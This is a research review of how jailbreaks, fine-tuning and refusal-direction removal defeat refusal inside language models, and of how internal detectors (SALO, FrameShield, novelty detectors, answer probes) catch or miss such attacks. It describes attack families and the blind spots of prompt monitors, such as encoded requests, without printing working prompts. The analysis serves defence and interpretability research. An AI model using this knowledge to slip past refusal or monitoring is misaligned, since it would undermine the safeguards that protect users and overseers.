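Restoring one direction didn't repair the fine-tuned models, so they might have lost the ability to refuse altogether. Lee and colleagues tested this by running each fine-tuned model and its original on the same tokens. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's entire hidden state with the original's, for the prompt and every token of the answer. The later layers kept their fine-tuned weights.

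Replacing the retrained model's hidden state with the original's in an early layer did little, but beyond a certain depth refusal returned abruptly. In one set of runs on Llama-3.1-8B, refusal reached half its maximum at layer 15 of 32. The retrained model still has half its layers left to run at that point, and those layers can evidently turn the original's hidden state into a refusal. Restoring refusal by replacing the state at the last layer would not show this, because the original model has finished its computation by then.

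This result is more convincing because, in the control, states from a harmless prompt restored almost no refusals. In Kwon's experiment with forced openings, by contrast, almost any foreign state made the model refuse.

Kabir and Tiganj's failed repair restored one direction, while this successful one restored the whole state. Both included Llama-3.1-8B. The different results suggest that supervised fine-tuning changes refusal along many directions at once, though the comparison is loose because the retrained models were different.

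### Two kinds of fine-tuning

The idea that equally harmful models can fail differently predates these studies. Leong, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways in *No Two Devils Alike* (2024). One used explicit harmful requests and answers, and the other gave the model a new identity. Both raised the model's average harmfulness rating from nearly 1 to about 4.5 out of 5.

The researchers took the difference between the original model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured at the last token of the prompt, and used it to probe the retrained models. Training on harmful examples left the two groups easy to separate in the middle layers but much harder to separate above layer 19. After the identity training, the separation looked much like the original model's in every layer.

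Leong and colleagues interpret the drop as the model failing to pass on its recognition of harm. But later work found that refusal tends to show at the last token of the prompt, so the probe may have been detecting refusal rather than recognition of harm. Leong and colleagues' measures also mainly test whether the groups can be told apart, so the identity training could have brought them closer together without changing those measures much, as ordinary fine-tuning did in the study by Cao and colleagues.

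The two kinds of training also affected the models' first words differently. Training on harmful examples lowered the scores of common refusal words such as "Sorry" by an average of 7.0, while the identity training lowered them by 3.9. Both kinds of training raised the scores of common opening words for compliant answers by similar amounts (4.1 and 3.9). The identity training therefore seems to have left more of the tendency to refuse in place and outweighed it, which fits the account in which a refusal signal arises but is overridden.

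Changes to the opening words don't fully explain these failures, however. When Leong and colleagues forced the retrained models to begin with up to 50 tokens of a refusal, the models still produced unsafe content about half as often as they did without the forced refusal, and the identity-trained model did so more often than the other. Qi and colleagues had found that a forced refusal made even the base version of Llama-2-7B almost entirely safe. Retraining had apparently weakened the ordinary tendency to finish a refusal, which forcing the opening words doesn't change.

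These results all come from a single model, and its two trained versions may not be typical of their kinds. Cao and colleagues found that repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random seed could change the rate of harmful compliance by up to 26 percentage points.

### How clean is the removal of refusal?

Removing the refusal direction is the most targeted of the three methods, and it usually has little effect on capability. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) tested 42 edited models, made with several removal methods, and found that changes in average capability ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9.

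Editing a model to comply can also change its behavior in ways that capability tests miss. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), edited models bet on a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for a Gemma model and 7.4 for a Qwen model. They also gave longer justifications for their decisions. The edit made the Gemma model less confident and the Qwen model more confident. The refusal direction therefore seems to carry information about more than refusal, and what else it carries depends on the model.

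This also makes the similarity results harder to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B, the edited model stayed fairly close to the original until the deeper layers, but in Llama-3.1-8B it began to diverge much earlier. Even a simple edit to the weights can have wide effects on the hidden states, because every later layer processes what the edit changed.

### What carries over to attacks on the prompt?

A jailbreak prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause the kind of damage that supervised fine-tuning does. In a new conversation without the jailbreak, the model will refuse the same request as usual. So even though simple repairs don't work well on fine-tuned models, that is no reason to expect them to work poorly on a model under a roleplay or suffix attack.

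Removing the refusal direction looks more like a suffix attack, since successful suffixes also lower the refusal signal. But similar measurements along one direction can have quite different causes. The edit acts on every token of every prompt, while a suffix acts mainly by drawing attention at the answer-start tokens.

Under both ordinary fine-tuning and roleplay, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests remains at the request but shrinks at the start of the answer. Fine-tuned models that still refused kept 0.87 of this contrast at the start of the answer, while roleplay prompts that the model still refused kept only 0.26 to 0.30. The two studies used different measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But the fine-tuned models read plain requests, so the size of the gap supports the view that much of the drop under roleplay comes from the added text.

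Different routes past refusal may also converge afterwards. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* removed roughly 0.001% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Harmful answers then became much rarer, whether the attack forced the opening of the answer, removed refusal, or did both. Models that could no longer refuse often produced incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer.

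Those weights seem necessary for writing harmful answers, regardless of what leads the model to write them. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the ability, although some of the new answers looked like harmful instructions but had no useful content. A prompt attack cannot restore the missing ability this way, so it has to rely on what the model can already write.

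## Do different attacks share a common internal change?

Every successful jailbreak makes the model answer instead of refusing, so the hidden states behind these answers must resemble one another at some point. It is unclear how early the resemblance begins. Attacks may all produce the answer through the same internal change, such as weakening the model's recognition of harm, or they may make different changes that lead to the same later state, such as a missing refusal signal.

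A defence that undoes a shared cause would repair what went wrong in every attack. Countering a shared effect could also stop the attacks, but it might do so just by making the model more likely to refuse, even when requests are harmless.

The model's architecture rules out some shared causes. Adding a suffix leaves the hidden states at the request tokens unchanged, but encoding the request must change them, so no single change at those tokens can explain both attacks. Writing an opening into the model's turn leaves the hidden states unchanged at both the request tokens and the answer-start tokens. A change common to every family of attacks would therefore have to occur in the answer itself, although some families could still share an earlier change.

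### Vectors that stop other attacks

The best-known evidence for a common mechanism comes from work that predates Ball's study of suffixes. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests in four older chat models. For each type that worked well, they computed a jailbreak vector:

v = (mean hidden state, request inside the attack) − (mean hidden state, plain request)

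The vectors for different jailbreak types mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Two random vectors with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so the jailbreak vectors have something in common. But at a similarity of 0.5, only a quarter of one vector's squared length lies along the other, so most of each vector is not shared with the other type.

The researchers then subtracted the vector for one attack type while the model processed successful attacks of other types. This cut attack success to between 0% and 14%, compared with 57% to 71% for random vectors. The random vectors also stopped some attacks, though far fewer, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any way.

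Ball and colleagues suggested that the common mechanism is a drop in perceived harmfulness. In the version published in March 2026, they still conclude that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce the model's perception of harm.

### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and ran them on Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained probes to predict from the last token of the prompt whether each attempt would succeed. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

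The probes were more than 80% accurate on new prompts from familiar attack methods in the two Llama models and Ministral, and at least 70% accurate in Gemma and Qwen. The researchers then trained probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving out one method at a time. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Accuracy on unfamiliar methods was consistently higher in Ministral, which had no explicit safety training.

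Kirch and colleagues conclude from the poor transfer that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, but there are two other explanations for the poor transfer.

One explanation is that the probes partly learned to recognise attacks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median method worked on 4% of requests and the best on 40%, so a few methods supplied a large share of the successes. A probe can score well on familiar methods by identifying the strong ones from their wording. This does not help with a new method, even if it works in the same way.

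Accuracy also depends on where the probe draws the line between success and failure. Suppose a new attack works on 30% of requests, and its wording pushes every prompt onto the success side of that line. The probe then predicts success every time and is right only 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It might still give the successful prompts the highest scores. An AUC would show whether it did, because it measures ranking.

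#### Changing what the probes read

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models. With a linear probe, they added or subtracted a multiple of its weights from the hidden state at every token in a middle layer. A non-linear probe has no single direction to add, so they adjusted each hidden state in small steps until the probe's prediction moved by a chosen amount. They kept only settings that left scores on the MMLU knowledge test roughly unchanged.

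Steering worked better with a small neural network as the probe than with a linear probe. Pushing towards predicted attack success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers. Steering towards predicted failure reduced harmful answers more than a round of safety fine-tuning on the same data. The linear probe also reduced them when used to steer against success, but by less than the neural network did.

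The researchers take this as evidence that models encode the features behind jailbreak success non-linearly. The result could also reflect the method, because the non-linear version tailors its change to each hidden state, while the linear version adds the same vector to all of them. The linear and non-linear probes differed only modestly in accuracy.

The researchers tested the steering on 100 plain harmful requests, with no attack in the prompt, and it still affected how the models answered. This supports a shared component, because what the probes learned from the attacks can't be entirely specific to particular attacks. The obvious candidate is the tendency to refuse.

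### One direction with different thresholds

The two findings are compatible if attacks move the model along a common direction but the model complies at a different point along it for each attack family. Vectors would then transfer between families, because pushing back along the common direction would help against all of them. Probes would transfer poorly, because each family would need its own cut-off.

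In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) report measurements that fit this explanation well. They took the final layer's hidden state at the last input token for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and reduced these states to the two dimensions in which they varied most. They drew a line from the centre of the harmful group to the centre of the harmless group and measured where attacked prompts fell along it.

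The table converts their distances into each group of prompts' position along the line from the harmless centre (0%) to the harmful centre (100%). AutoDAN is the persona-style attack that He and colleagues also studied.

| Model | Plain request | Suffix: failed, worked | AutoDAN: failed, worked | Rewriting: failed, worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 94% | 80%, 50% | 83%, 51% | 41%, 32% |
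| Llama-2-13B | 99% | 83%, 47% | 65%, 49% | 45%, 41% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72% | 55%, 52% | 59%, 47% | 39%, 36% |
| Gemma-7B | 90% | 51%, 48% | 77%, 55% | 43%, 45% |

Within each family, successful attacks moved further towards the harmless group than failed ones, except for rewriting in Gemma-7B, where the harmful and harmless groups were barely separate to begin with.

The pattern does not hold between families. In all four models, failed rewriting attacks lay closer to the harmless group than successful suffix or AutoDAN attacks. In Llama-2-7B, a cut-off at 65% would separate the average failed suffix attack from the average successful one, but would misclassify the average failed rewriting attack as a success. A probe trained on suffix attacks could make the same error, even though both families move along the same line.

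Part of this gap may arise because Lin and colleagues count unrelated answers, as well as refusals, as failures. Rewriting can dilute a request until the model is answering a harmless question. Such a prompt should lie near the harmless group, and it would count as a failure because the answer doesn't help the attacker.

Even successful attacks stopped with 32% to 55% of the line to the harmless centre remaining. On average, jailbroken compliance therefore looked different from ordinary compliance on this measure. But the groups may overlap, so these averages don't show that the measure could identify individual attacks.

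### What subtracting a jailbreak vector does

A direction shared by different attacks could represent harmfulness, as Ball and colleagues propose, or refusal. They measured harmfulness mainly at the chat-template tag that ends the user's instruction. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* found mainly refusal at the end of the template, so the drop in harmfulness that Ball and colleagues measured may be mostly a drop in refusal.

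Two of their own results also count against the idea that attacks succeed by making the model perceive less harm. The drop in perceived harm was weaker when they averaged over the whole prompt instead of measuring at the tag. That average includes the attack's own words, so it isn't a clean measure of harm at the request, but a broad loss of perceived harm should have shown up there too. The size of the drop also didn't track how often an attack worked, as it should have if losing the perception of harm were what made attacks succeed.

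Ball and colleagues checked that their harmfulness direction affects behaviour. Adding it made the model refuse harmless questions, but adding a refusal direction would do that too.

#### How one attack's vector can repair another

The invented coordinates from the first section show how a vector can transfer between attacks that have different causes. A plain harmful request is at (8, 8), where the first number is harmfulness and the second is refusal. Suppose a roleplay attack leaves the harm signal intact but prevents refusal, at (8, 1), while an encoding attack hides the harm, at (1, 1). Their jailbreak vectors are:

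roleplay: (8, 1) − (8, 8) = (0, −7)

encoding: (1, 1) − (8, 8) = (−7, −7)

Subtracting the roleplay vector from the encoded request gives (1, 1) − (0, −7) = (1, 8). The model now refuses, because the subtraction adds back the refusal that both attacks removed. The encoding attack worked by keeping the model from detecting the harm, and the subtraction doesn't change that.

The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 0.71. Real vectors also reflect the wording of each attack. If each attack shifts the hidden state by 6 along a dimension of its own, the vectors become (0, −7, 6, 0) and (−7, −7, 0, 6), and their similarity falls to 0.46. This is within the range that Ball and colleagues found, so the similarities they found are no higher than we would expect from attacks that share only a loss of refusal.

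#### The vector from an attack that rarely works

One of the 25 attack types translated the request into Italian, which rarely got a harmful answer. Subtracting the Italian vector still stopped many attacks of other types, so a vector can evidently block jailbreaks without containing a mechanism that causes them.

Translation may weaken the refusal signal slightly, though usually not enough for the model to comply. If so, subtracting the translation vector would strengthen refusal in the other attacks. The subtraction may instead move any altered prompt back towards the typical plain harmful request, which the model refuses. Either way, the translation vector is a better control than a random one because it comes from a real change to the prompt. Compared with this control, the transfer between jailbreak vectors is much less striking.

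*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found similar transfer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. The study computed a jailbreak direction from each of three collections of attacks and used each direction as a defence on all three. Attack success varied by at most 1.7 percentage points depending on which collection the direction came from. Directions computed from one category of harm, such as privacy violations or violence, also worked on the other categories.

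These directions came from comparing jailbroken prompts with refused ones, so much of what they capture should be refusal. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary between categories of harm, while refusal directions are more consistent. A direction that works equally well for fraud and violence therefore looks more like a refusal direction than a harmfulness direction. The experiment also shows transfer across topics and collections, which is a weaker finding than transfer across attack families.

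### Do attacks converge on a loss of refusal?

The evidence so far fits the idea that attacks begin differently but end in the same loss of refusal before the model answers, although two studies found attacks that don't follow this pattern.

In Llama-2-7B, most of the attacks that He and colleagues studied gave similar probe results in the early layers and diverged only later, which is nearly the reverse order. The early similarity is hard to interpret because the probes had not yet reached their full accuracy in those layers. The later divergence is a bigger problem for the idea of a common change. When the researchers translated hidden states into words, one rewriting prompt produced refusal words from the middle layers to the last, and no words of agreement.

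That evidence comes from a single prompt, which may have led to an apology before any harmful content. But the refusal signal also stayed active under the rewriting attack that Chua and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B, so rewriting may be an exception, at least in some models. Yeo and colleagues found that refusal features did weaken when rewriting succeeded, so the effect varies even among rewriting attacks.

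#### Explaining one attack at a time

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue against seeking a single explanation for all attacks. They reason that different attacks may strengthen or weaken different concepts, and that an attack that works for one kind of harm may fail for another. Instead, they look for the smallest set of internal changes that restores refusal in each successful attack from the collection that Kirch and colleagues assembled.

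Their method compares the attacked prompt with the plain request. The two have different lengths, so it stretches or shrinks the plain request until each token in the attacked prompt has a counterpart. It then resets one sparse autoencoder feature at one token to its value in the plain run and recalculates. It repeats this, each time choosing the change estimated to bring the model's first word closest to the original refusal.

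In Llama-3.1-8B, about six changes were enough on average, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20. Each change restores a value from the plain request, so the method can only undo differences between the two prompts. This makes the result more informative than adding a refusal direction.

In layer 3, most of the changes were in the user's message. In layer 7, they were not strongly concentrated anywhere, and by layer 15 they had shifted towards the answer-start tokens. We would expect this pattern if attacks act at various places in the message and their effects then collect at the start of the answer. But the figures combine all the attacks, so we can't tell from them whether different families of attack need different early changes. Information about plain requests probably moves the same way.

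Kumar and Ahuja closely examined one persona prompt that got Llama-3.1-8B to explain how to acquire firearms illegally. At layer 11, two changes restored refusal. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests at an answer-start token, and the other weakened a feature for harmless coding requests at a punctuation mark in the message. The attack seems to have weakened the model's response to harm and made the request look like ordinary programming.

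At layer 3, the same attack took five changes, most of which weakened features associated with harmless text. The last change strengthened a feature for harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely. The researchers suspect that they misinterpreted this feature. Feature labels are therefore least reliable in the early layers, where different causes ought to be easiest to see. The method also judges success by the first word of the answer, but a model can begin with a refusal and then comply.

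#### A shared stage after refusal has failed

Different attacks seem to rely on some of the same weights to write the harmful answer. The weight removal in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* worked against eight jailbreaks, and weights chosen for their role in writing malware also contributed to hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

We can learn little from this shared dependence about how the attacks got past refusal. All eight jailbreaks make the model write harmful text, so we would expect them to depend on whatever the model uses to write it.

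### An experiment to separate cause from effect

The existing results favour a shared effect over a shared cause, but no one has tested the two directly. A good test would use requests that a model refuses when asked plainly but answers under both roleplay and encoding. For each attack family, researchers would find an early-layer change at the user's message tokens and a late-layer change at the answer-start tokens that restore refusal, then check whether those changes also restore refusal in the other family.

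| Repair taken from the other family | If the cause is shared | If only the effect is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Early, in the user's message | Refusal returns | Little happens |
| Late, at the answer-start tokens | Refusal returns | Refusal returns |

Only the early repair can decide the question. The vectors from Ball and colleagues include whatever refusal signal an attack removed, so their transfer fits both columns. The early repair would have to exclude the refusal direction for the same reason. Researchers would also need to check that later layers restore refusal because the model again represents the request as harmful, for instance by measuring activity along the harmfulness direction at the last request token after the repair.

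Three comparisons would guard against misleading results. Applying the repairs to harmless requests in the same attack text would show whether the repairs make the model refuse everything. Computing repairs from failed attacks would show how much of the effect depends on the attack's wording. Computing them from a translation that seldom works as a jailbreak would show whether any altered prompt can produce a working repair, as the Italian vector suggests.

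Suffix attacks would need a separate test because they act on attention at the answer-start tokens and leave no damage to repair at the request tokens. They could still share a cause with roleplay attacks if both prevent the same attention heads from carrying evidence of harm forward. Researchers could test this by restoring those heads' normal outputs in both kinds of attack and checking whether the same heads bring back refusal in each.

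## Can a detector trained on known attacks catch new ones?

If successful attacks share an internal signature, a detector trained on some of them should recognise the others. But it might also catch a new attack by detecting harm in the request, wording that attacks tend to share, or a sign that the model is about to comply. Only the last is close to an internal signature of jailbroken compliance.

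### Harm, attack wording and success

Imagine three perfect detectors, one for each of these properties. The table shows how many prompts each would flag in five invented groups of 100:

| Prompts | Harm detector | Attack-wording detector | Success detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless requests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful requests, attack succeeded | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful requests, attack failed | 100 | 100 | 0 |
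| Plain harmful requests, refused | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless requests in attack wording | 0 | 100 | 0 |

On a test with only the first two groups, all three detectors score 100%. Across all five groups, any two detectors disagree on 200 of the 500 prompts, so a perfect harm detector is only 60% accurate at detecting attack wording and 60% accurate at detecting success.

To show that a detector responds to harm, the test needs harmless requests in attack wording as well as plain harmful requests. A detector that flags anything containing either harm or attack wording would get the first four groups right, even if it recognised attacks only by their style. But it would also flag all 100 harmless requests in attack wording. Such requests matter in practice too, since people write stories with personas, paste in program code and ask for answers in a set format.

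Comparing failed attacks with successful ones tests whether a detector recognizes success, because both contain harmful requests and attack wording. Kirch and colleagues trained their probes on this comparison, and the probes transferred poorly to new attack methods. Most newer detectors have an easier task than telling successful attacks from failed ones.

### Training on harm alone

One way to prepare for unknown attacks is to leave attacks out of the training data. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector called SALO on about 5,500 prompts, after removing any that were marked as jailbreaks or longer than 400 tokens. They then tested it on suffixes, forced openings and AutoDAN's persona prompts.

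The design is based on activation patching. Hidden states from a request about a bomb were copied into a matching request about a cake to find where this made the model refuse. Across 40 such pairs, the effect was strongest in the middle layers, at the tokens just after the harmful word. In Llama-3.2-3B, patching one token there across three layers caused refusal in about 60% of cases at best, compared with about 30% at the last token of the prompt.

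SALO therefore reads every token of the prompt in a band of middle layers. It slides small filters over neighbouring tokens and layers, keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the prompt, and combines these responses into one score. The researchers set the cut-off so that SALO flagged 10% of the harmless questions in XSTest. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts it flagged, with the results for an ordinary linear probe in brackets:

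| Model | Plain request | Forced opening | Suffix | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0 (99.0) | 99.4 (96.5) | 88.3 (82.9) | 98.8 (99.2) |
| Mistral-7B | 99.0 (98.7) | 99.4 (68.1) | 96.5 (71.0) | 98.8 (32.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.3 (93.4) | 98.8 (87.3) | 85.4 (64.2) | 100.0 (98.8) |

Other baselines did well on some attacks and badly on others. A filter for improbable text caught every suffix attack but none of the forced openings in Mistral. GradSafe, which examines the model's gradients, caught 76.4% of suffix attacks in Llama but only 17.7% in Qwen.

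SALO's results on suffixes and forced openings are less surprising given that it already flags nearly all plain harmful requests. Both attacks add text after the request, so they cannot change the request's hidden states. AutoDAN is a harder test because it puts persona text before the request, which can change how the model represents the request.

#### Catching every attack without reading harm

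A high detection rate can be misleading. For one of their simpler detectors, Hu and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in a prompt and measured how far the average lay along a harmful-minus-harmless direction. In both Qwen and Llama, this flagged 100% of the suffix attacks, forced openings and AutoDAN prompts, but only 26% of plain harmful requests in Qwen and 32% in Llama. On XSTest, which mixes harmless questions with unsafe ones, its AUC was just below 0.5, no better than guessing.

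This detector caught three kinds of attack that were missing from its training data, evidently without recognising harm. It probably responded to the length or style of the attacked prompts. The 10% false-positive rate couldn't show this because it was set on harmless questions that contained no attack text.

SALO does much better on plain harmful requests, and its AUC on XSTest is 0.93 to 0.95, so it clearly responds to something related to harm. It's less clear why it flags AutoDAN prompts. SALO keeps the strongest response anywhere in the prompt, so a long prompt has more chances to trigger an alarm. If each harmless token had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering one, a 20-token question would cause a false alarm 2% of the time, and a 400-token prompt 33% of the time. Testing SALO on long harmless roleplay prompts would show whether it has this problem.

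### Reading the framing

A detector can also be designed to judge a prompt by how it frames a request, regardless of what it requests. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write some prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, and others that share a framing but differ in goal. They added the original prompts and an unframed version of each goal, for a total of 6,269 prompts. They then used this dataset to train a small network that splits a model's hidden state into a goal vector and a framing vector.

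Their detector, FrameShield, learns from the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags any prompt whose vector differs too much from them. The researchers set the cut-off at the 95th percentile, which should flag about 5% of harmless prompts.

FrameShield was 74% to 94% accurate across eight models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters when it used the most informative layer of each model. JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads internal states, was 59% to 75% accurate. The improvement ranged from 1 percentage point in Llama-3-8B to 28 points in Qwen2.5-7B.

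A detector's accuracy doesn't show how many false alarms it raises. A version of FrameShield that reads the last layer was 58% accurate in Llama-2-7B, with an F1 score of 0.70. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If half of the test prompts were harmless, these scores imply that the detector flagged roughly 80% of the harmless ones. The same calculation for Mistral-7B gives only a few percent. The intended false-alarm rate of 5% evidently doesn't hold in every model.

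The split between goal and framing is also incomplete. In Llama-3-8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variance in the framing vector, and differences in goal explained 18%. Farzam and colleagues deliberately allow some overlap because not every framing makes sense with every goal. The overlap means FrameShield may be detecting some of the harm as well as the framing.

The researchers argue that a detector based on framing can handle unseen goals, but a new attack usually brings a new framing for an old goal. The training pairs and test prompts come from the same collection, which grew out of jailbreaks made by one method, PAIR, in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request to get past another model's refusals. The results therefore provide little evidence about unfamiliar framings. Researchers could use the collection's design to add the missing control by putting harmless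 goals into jailbreak framings and reporting those results separately.

#### The same traces in models without refusal

Attack wording leaves internal traces even in models with little safety training to bypass. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compared jailbreak prompts with harmless ones in eight models of 2.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models included base models, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal removed, and Mamba-2.8B, which isn't a transformer. At each layer, they compressed the hidden states to 20 numbers per prompt and trained a classifier on those numbers.

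The classifiers separated the two kinds of prompt well in all eight models, and could do so from early layers. This fits a signature of attack wording, which should appear in every model, better than a signature of defeated refusal, which should be much weaker in base models. Base models aren't a perfect control, though, because they can refuse some requests.

Kadali and Papalexakis do not report the obvious baseline, a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt. In the study by Lee and colleagues, just counting words separated harmful from harmless prompts fairly well, so an internal detector's accuracy is little evidence about the model unless the detector beats that kind of baseline.

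Kadali and Papalexakis also used their classifiers to try to block jailbreaks in the Llama model without refusal. They skipped every layer at which the classifier put the probability of a jailbreak above 70%. This prevented harmful answers to 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts and disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless ones. Skipping only the attention parts of those layers prevented 61 harmful answers and disrupted 8 harmless ones.

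This is weak evidence that the layers contain a jailbreak mechanism. The edited model rarely refuses, so the attack wording can't be what overcomes refusal. The researchers also counted broken or repetitive text as a successful defence, and skipping layers tends to produce such text. The experiment does show that the classifier can select jailbreak prompts for disruption while leaving most harmless prompts alone. But it doesn't test the classifier on an unseen attack family, because the training and test jailbreaks came from the same online collection and neither set included optimised suffixes.

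### Recognising that an attack is new

A developer could look for prompts that don't resemble any known attack, instead of training a detector on known attacks and hoping it transfers to new ones. Qian, Cui and colleagues tested this in October 2026, in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used eleven sources of prompts, including suffixes, automated rewriting, handwritten jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. In each run they left out one source and treated the others as known.

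For every known source, the method measures how far a new prompt's hidden state lies from the centre of that source's prompts, allowing for how widely they spread. It then compares this distance with the distances of n other prompts from the same source:

p = (1 + number of those prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1)

Suppose n is 99 and four of the prompts are at least as far away. Then p is 5/100, or 0.05, and the evidence against that source is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. A single unusual prompt means little, so a detector called Persist-3 averages this evidence over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm only if the average is high for every known source three times in a row. Another detector, SR-DKW, accumulates evidence over the whole history.

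The researchers tested Persist-3 and SR-DKW on streams of 1,000 prompts that switched to the unseen source halfway through. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the switches and SR-DKW detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. When the stream switched from one known source to another, Persist-3 raised an alarm 0.6% of the time and SR-DKW 0.3%.

These false-alarm rates apply only to known attacks, because the streams contained no harmless prompts. The method detects that an attack is unfamiliar, but not that a prompt is an attack or that the attack will work.

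#### Distance from the known attacks

Some unseen sources were much easier to detect than others. For each one, Qian and colleagues found the known source that fitted it best, calculated the average evidence against that known source, and subtracted the alarm threshold. The correlation between this margin and the detection rate was 0.98 across the eleven sources.

We should expect a high correlation because the detector raises its alarm when that same evidence exceeds the threshold, so the figure mainly confirms that the detector works as designed. The differences between sources are more informative, since they mean that some new methods produce hidden states much like those of a known method while others don't.

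An ordinary classifier should do best on a new attack that resembles one from its training set, which is where a novelty detector does worst. Leaving out one persona attack while training on several similar ones is therefore an easy test for a classifier. The test becomes hard only if researchers leave out the whole family of persona attacks.

Combining the two approaches can stop more attacks than using an existing detector alone. In a test on recorded prompts for Llama-2-7B, the existing detector MTK stopped 39.7% of the attacks that would have succeeded. Adding Persist-3 raised this to 47.1%, and adding SR-DKW raised it to 49.7%. For Prompt Guard 2, the same additions raised the share from 30.4% to 37.4% and 40.0%, respectively.

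After an alarm, the system sends every later prompt in the stream for stricter review, so the gain requires many extra reviews. For every 100 extra prompts reviewed, it stopped only five to eight more attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The calculation assumes that the stricter review always prevents a harmful answer.

### Reading the prompt or reading the answer

A monitor that reads the prompt can act before the model writes anything, but some attacks leave little to detect at that point. The table combines the evidence from earlier sections with what the architecture allows:

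| Attack family | Harm signal before the answer | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | Intact at the request, but the last prompt token can look harmless | Should appear with the harmful text |
| Forced opening | Intact at the request and the answer-start tokens | Should appear, but the opening's own words can mislead a probe |
| Roleplay | Mostly intact at the request, weak at the answer-start tokens | Strong in Llama-3.1-8B |
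| Rewriting | Varies by model and by study | Strong in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Encoding | May be missing | May appear once the model spells out the request, but weak for program code in Llama-3.1-8B |

How many attacks a prompt monitor catches depends heavily on which tokens it reads. Hu and colleagues also tested a simple harm direction at the last token of the prompt. At the same 10% false-positive rate on XSTest, it caught 0.4% of suffix attacks in Llama-3.1-8B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. SALO, which reads every token, caught more than 85% in both. Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' detector, avoids much of this problem by reading the last token of the request itself.

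Encoded requests are the main weakness of prompt monitors. Hu and colleagues warn that SALO may miss a Base64 request if the model doesn't work out what it means. A monitor that reads the answer could still catch the attack if the model decodes the request as it writes. If the model never decodes the request, it probably won't produce a useful harmful answer.

Detection takes longer when the monitor reads the answer. A monitor that averages over 32 tokens, as Chua and colleagues did when they measured harm during answers, has to wait for about two dozen words. If the service displays each word immediately, the user has already seen them. Holding back the first 32 tokens would prevent this but briefly delay the response. Catching a harmful passage that starts later would require continuous monitoring.

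The novelty detectors from Qian and colleagues have a different kind of delay, measured in whole prompts. When they detected a switch in the shorter streams, Persist-3 took an average of nine prompts to raise an alarm and SR-DKW took twelve. That may be fast enough to notice a new method spreading among users, but it is too slow to stop an attacker who needs only one prompt.

An internal monitor that reads the answer can more easily tell a successful attack from a failed one, because the harmful text or the refusal is already there. But a separate classifier that reads only the text could do this too, so the internal monitor is worthwhile only if it is faster, more accurate or less compute-intensive.

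#### Is the probe only reading the opening words?

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, proposed a probe that averages the hidden states of the first five tokens the model writes and stops the answer if the score is too high. The first version of the paper, from June, reported strong results against forced openings. In November, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code had left the paper's empirical results unsupported. Mitra's tests are still useful for checking whether a probe detects harmful answers or only the phrases that introduce them.

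One test uses forced openings that share no meaningful words with those in the training data. Half keep the same eager tone, while the other half switch to a casual, formal, military or machine-like style. A probe that detects only particular words should fail on both halves, while one that detects the tone should succeed only on the first half.

Another test begins answers to harmless requests with the same openings. If the probe stops those answers too, it's responding to the opening. Mitra also varied the length of the openings and checked whether typical words of agreement were more common in the answers the probe stopped. Both are simple checks for whether a probe relies on something superficial.

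The labels need checking as well. Suppose a grader sees only the first five tokens of an answer, the same tokens the probe reads. An answer that starts with "Sure, here's how to" could get both a harmful label and a high probe score, even if it goes on to decline. Mitra therefore repeated the grading with 30 tokens. Detection rates should also count only harmful answers, since a failed attack leaves no jailbreak to detect.

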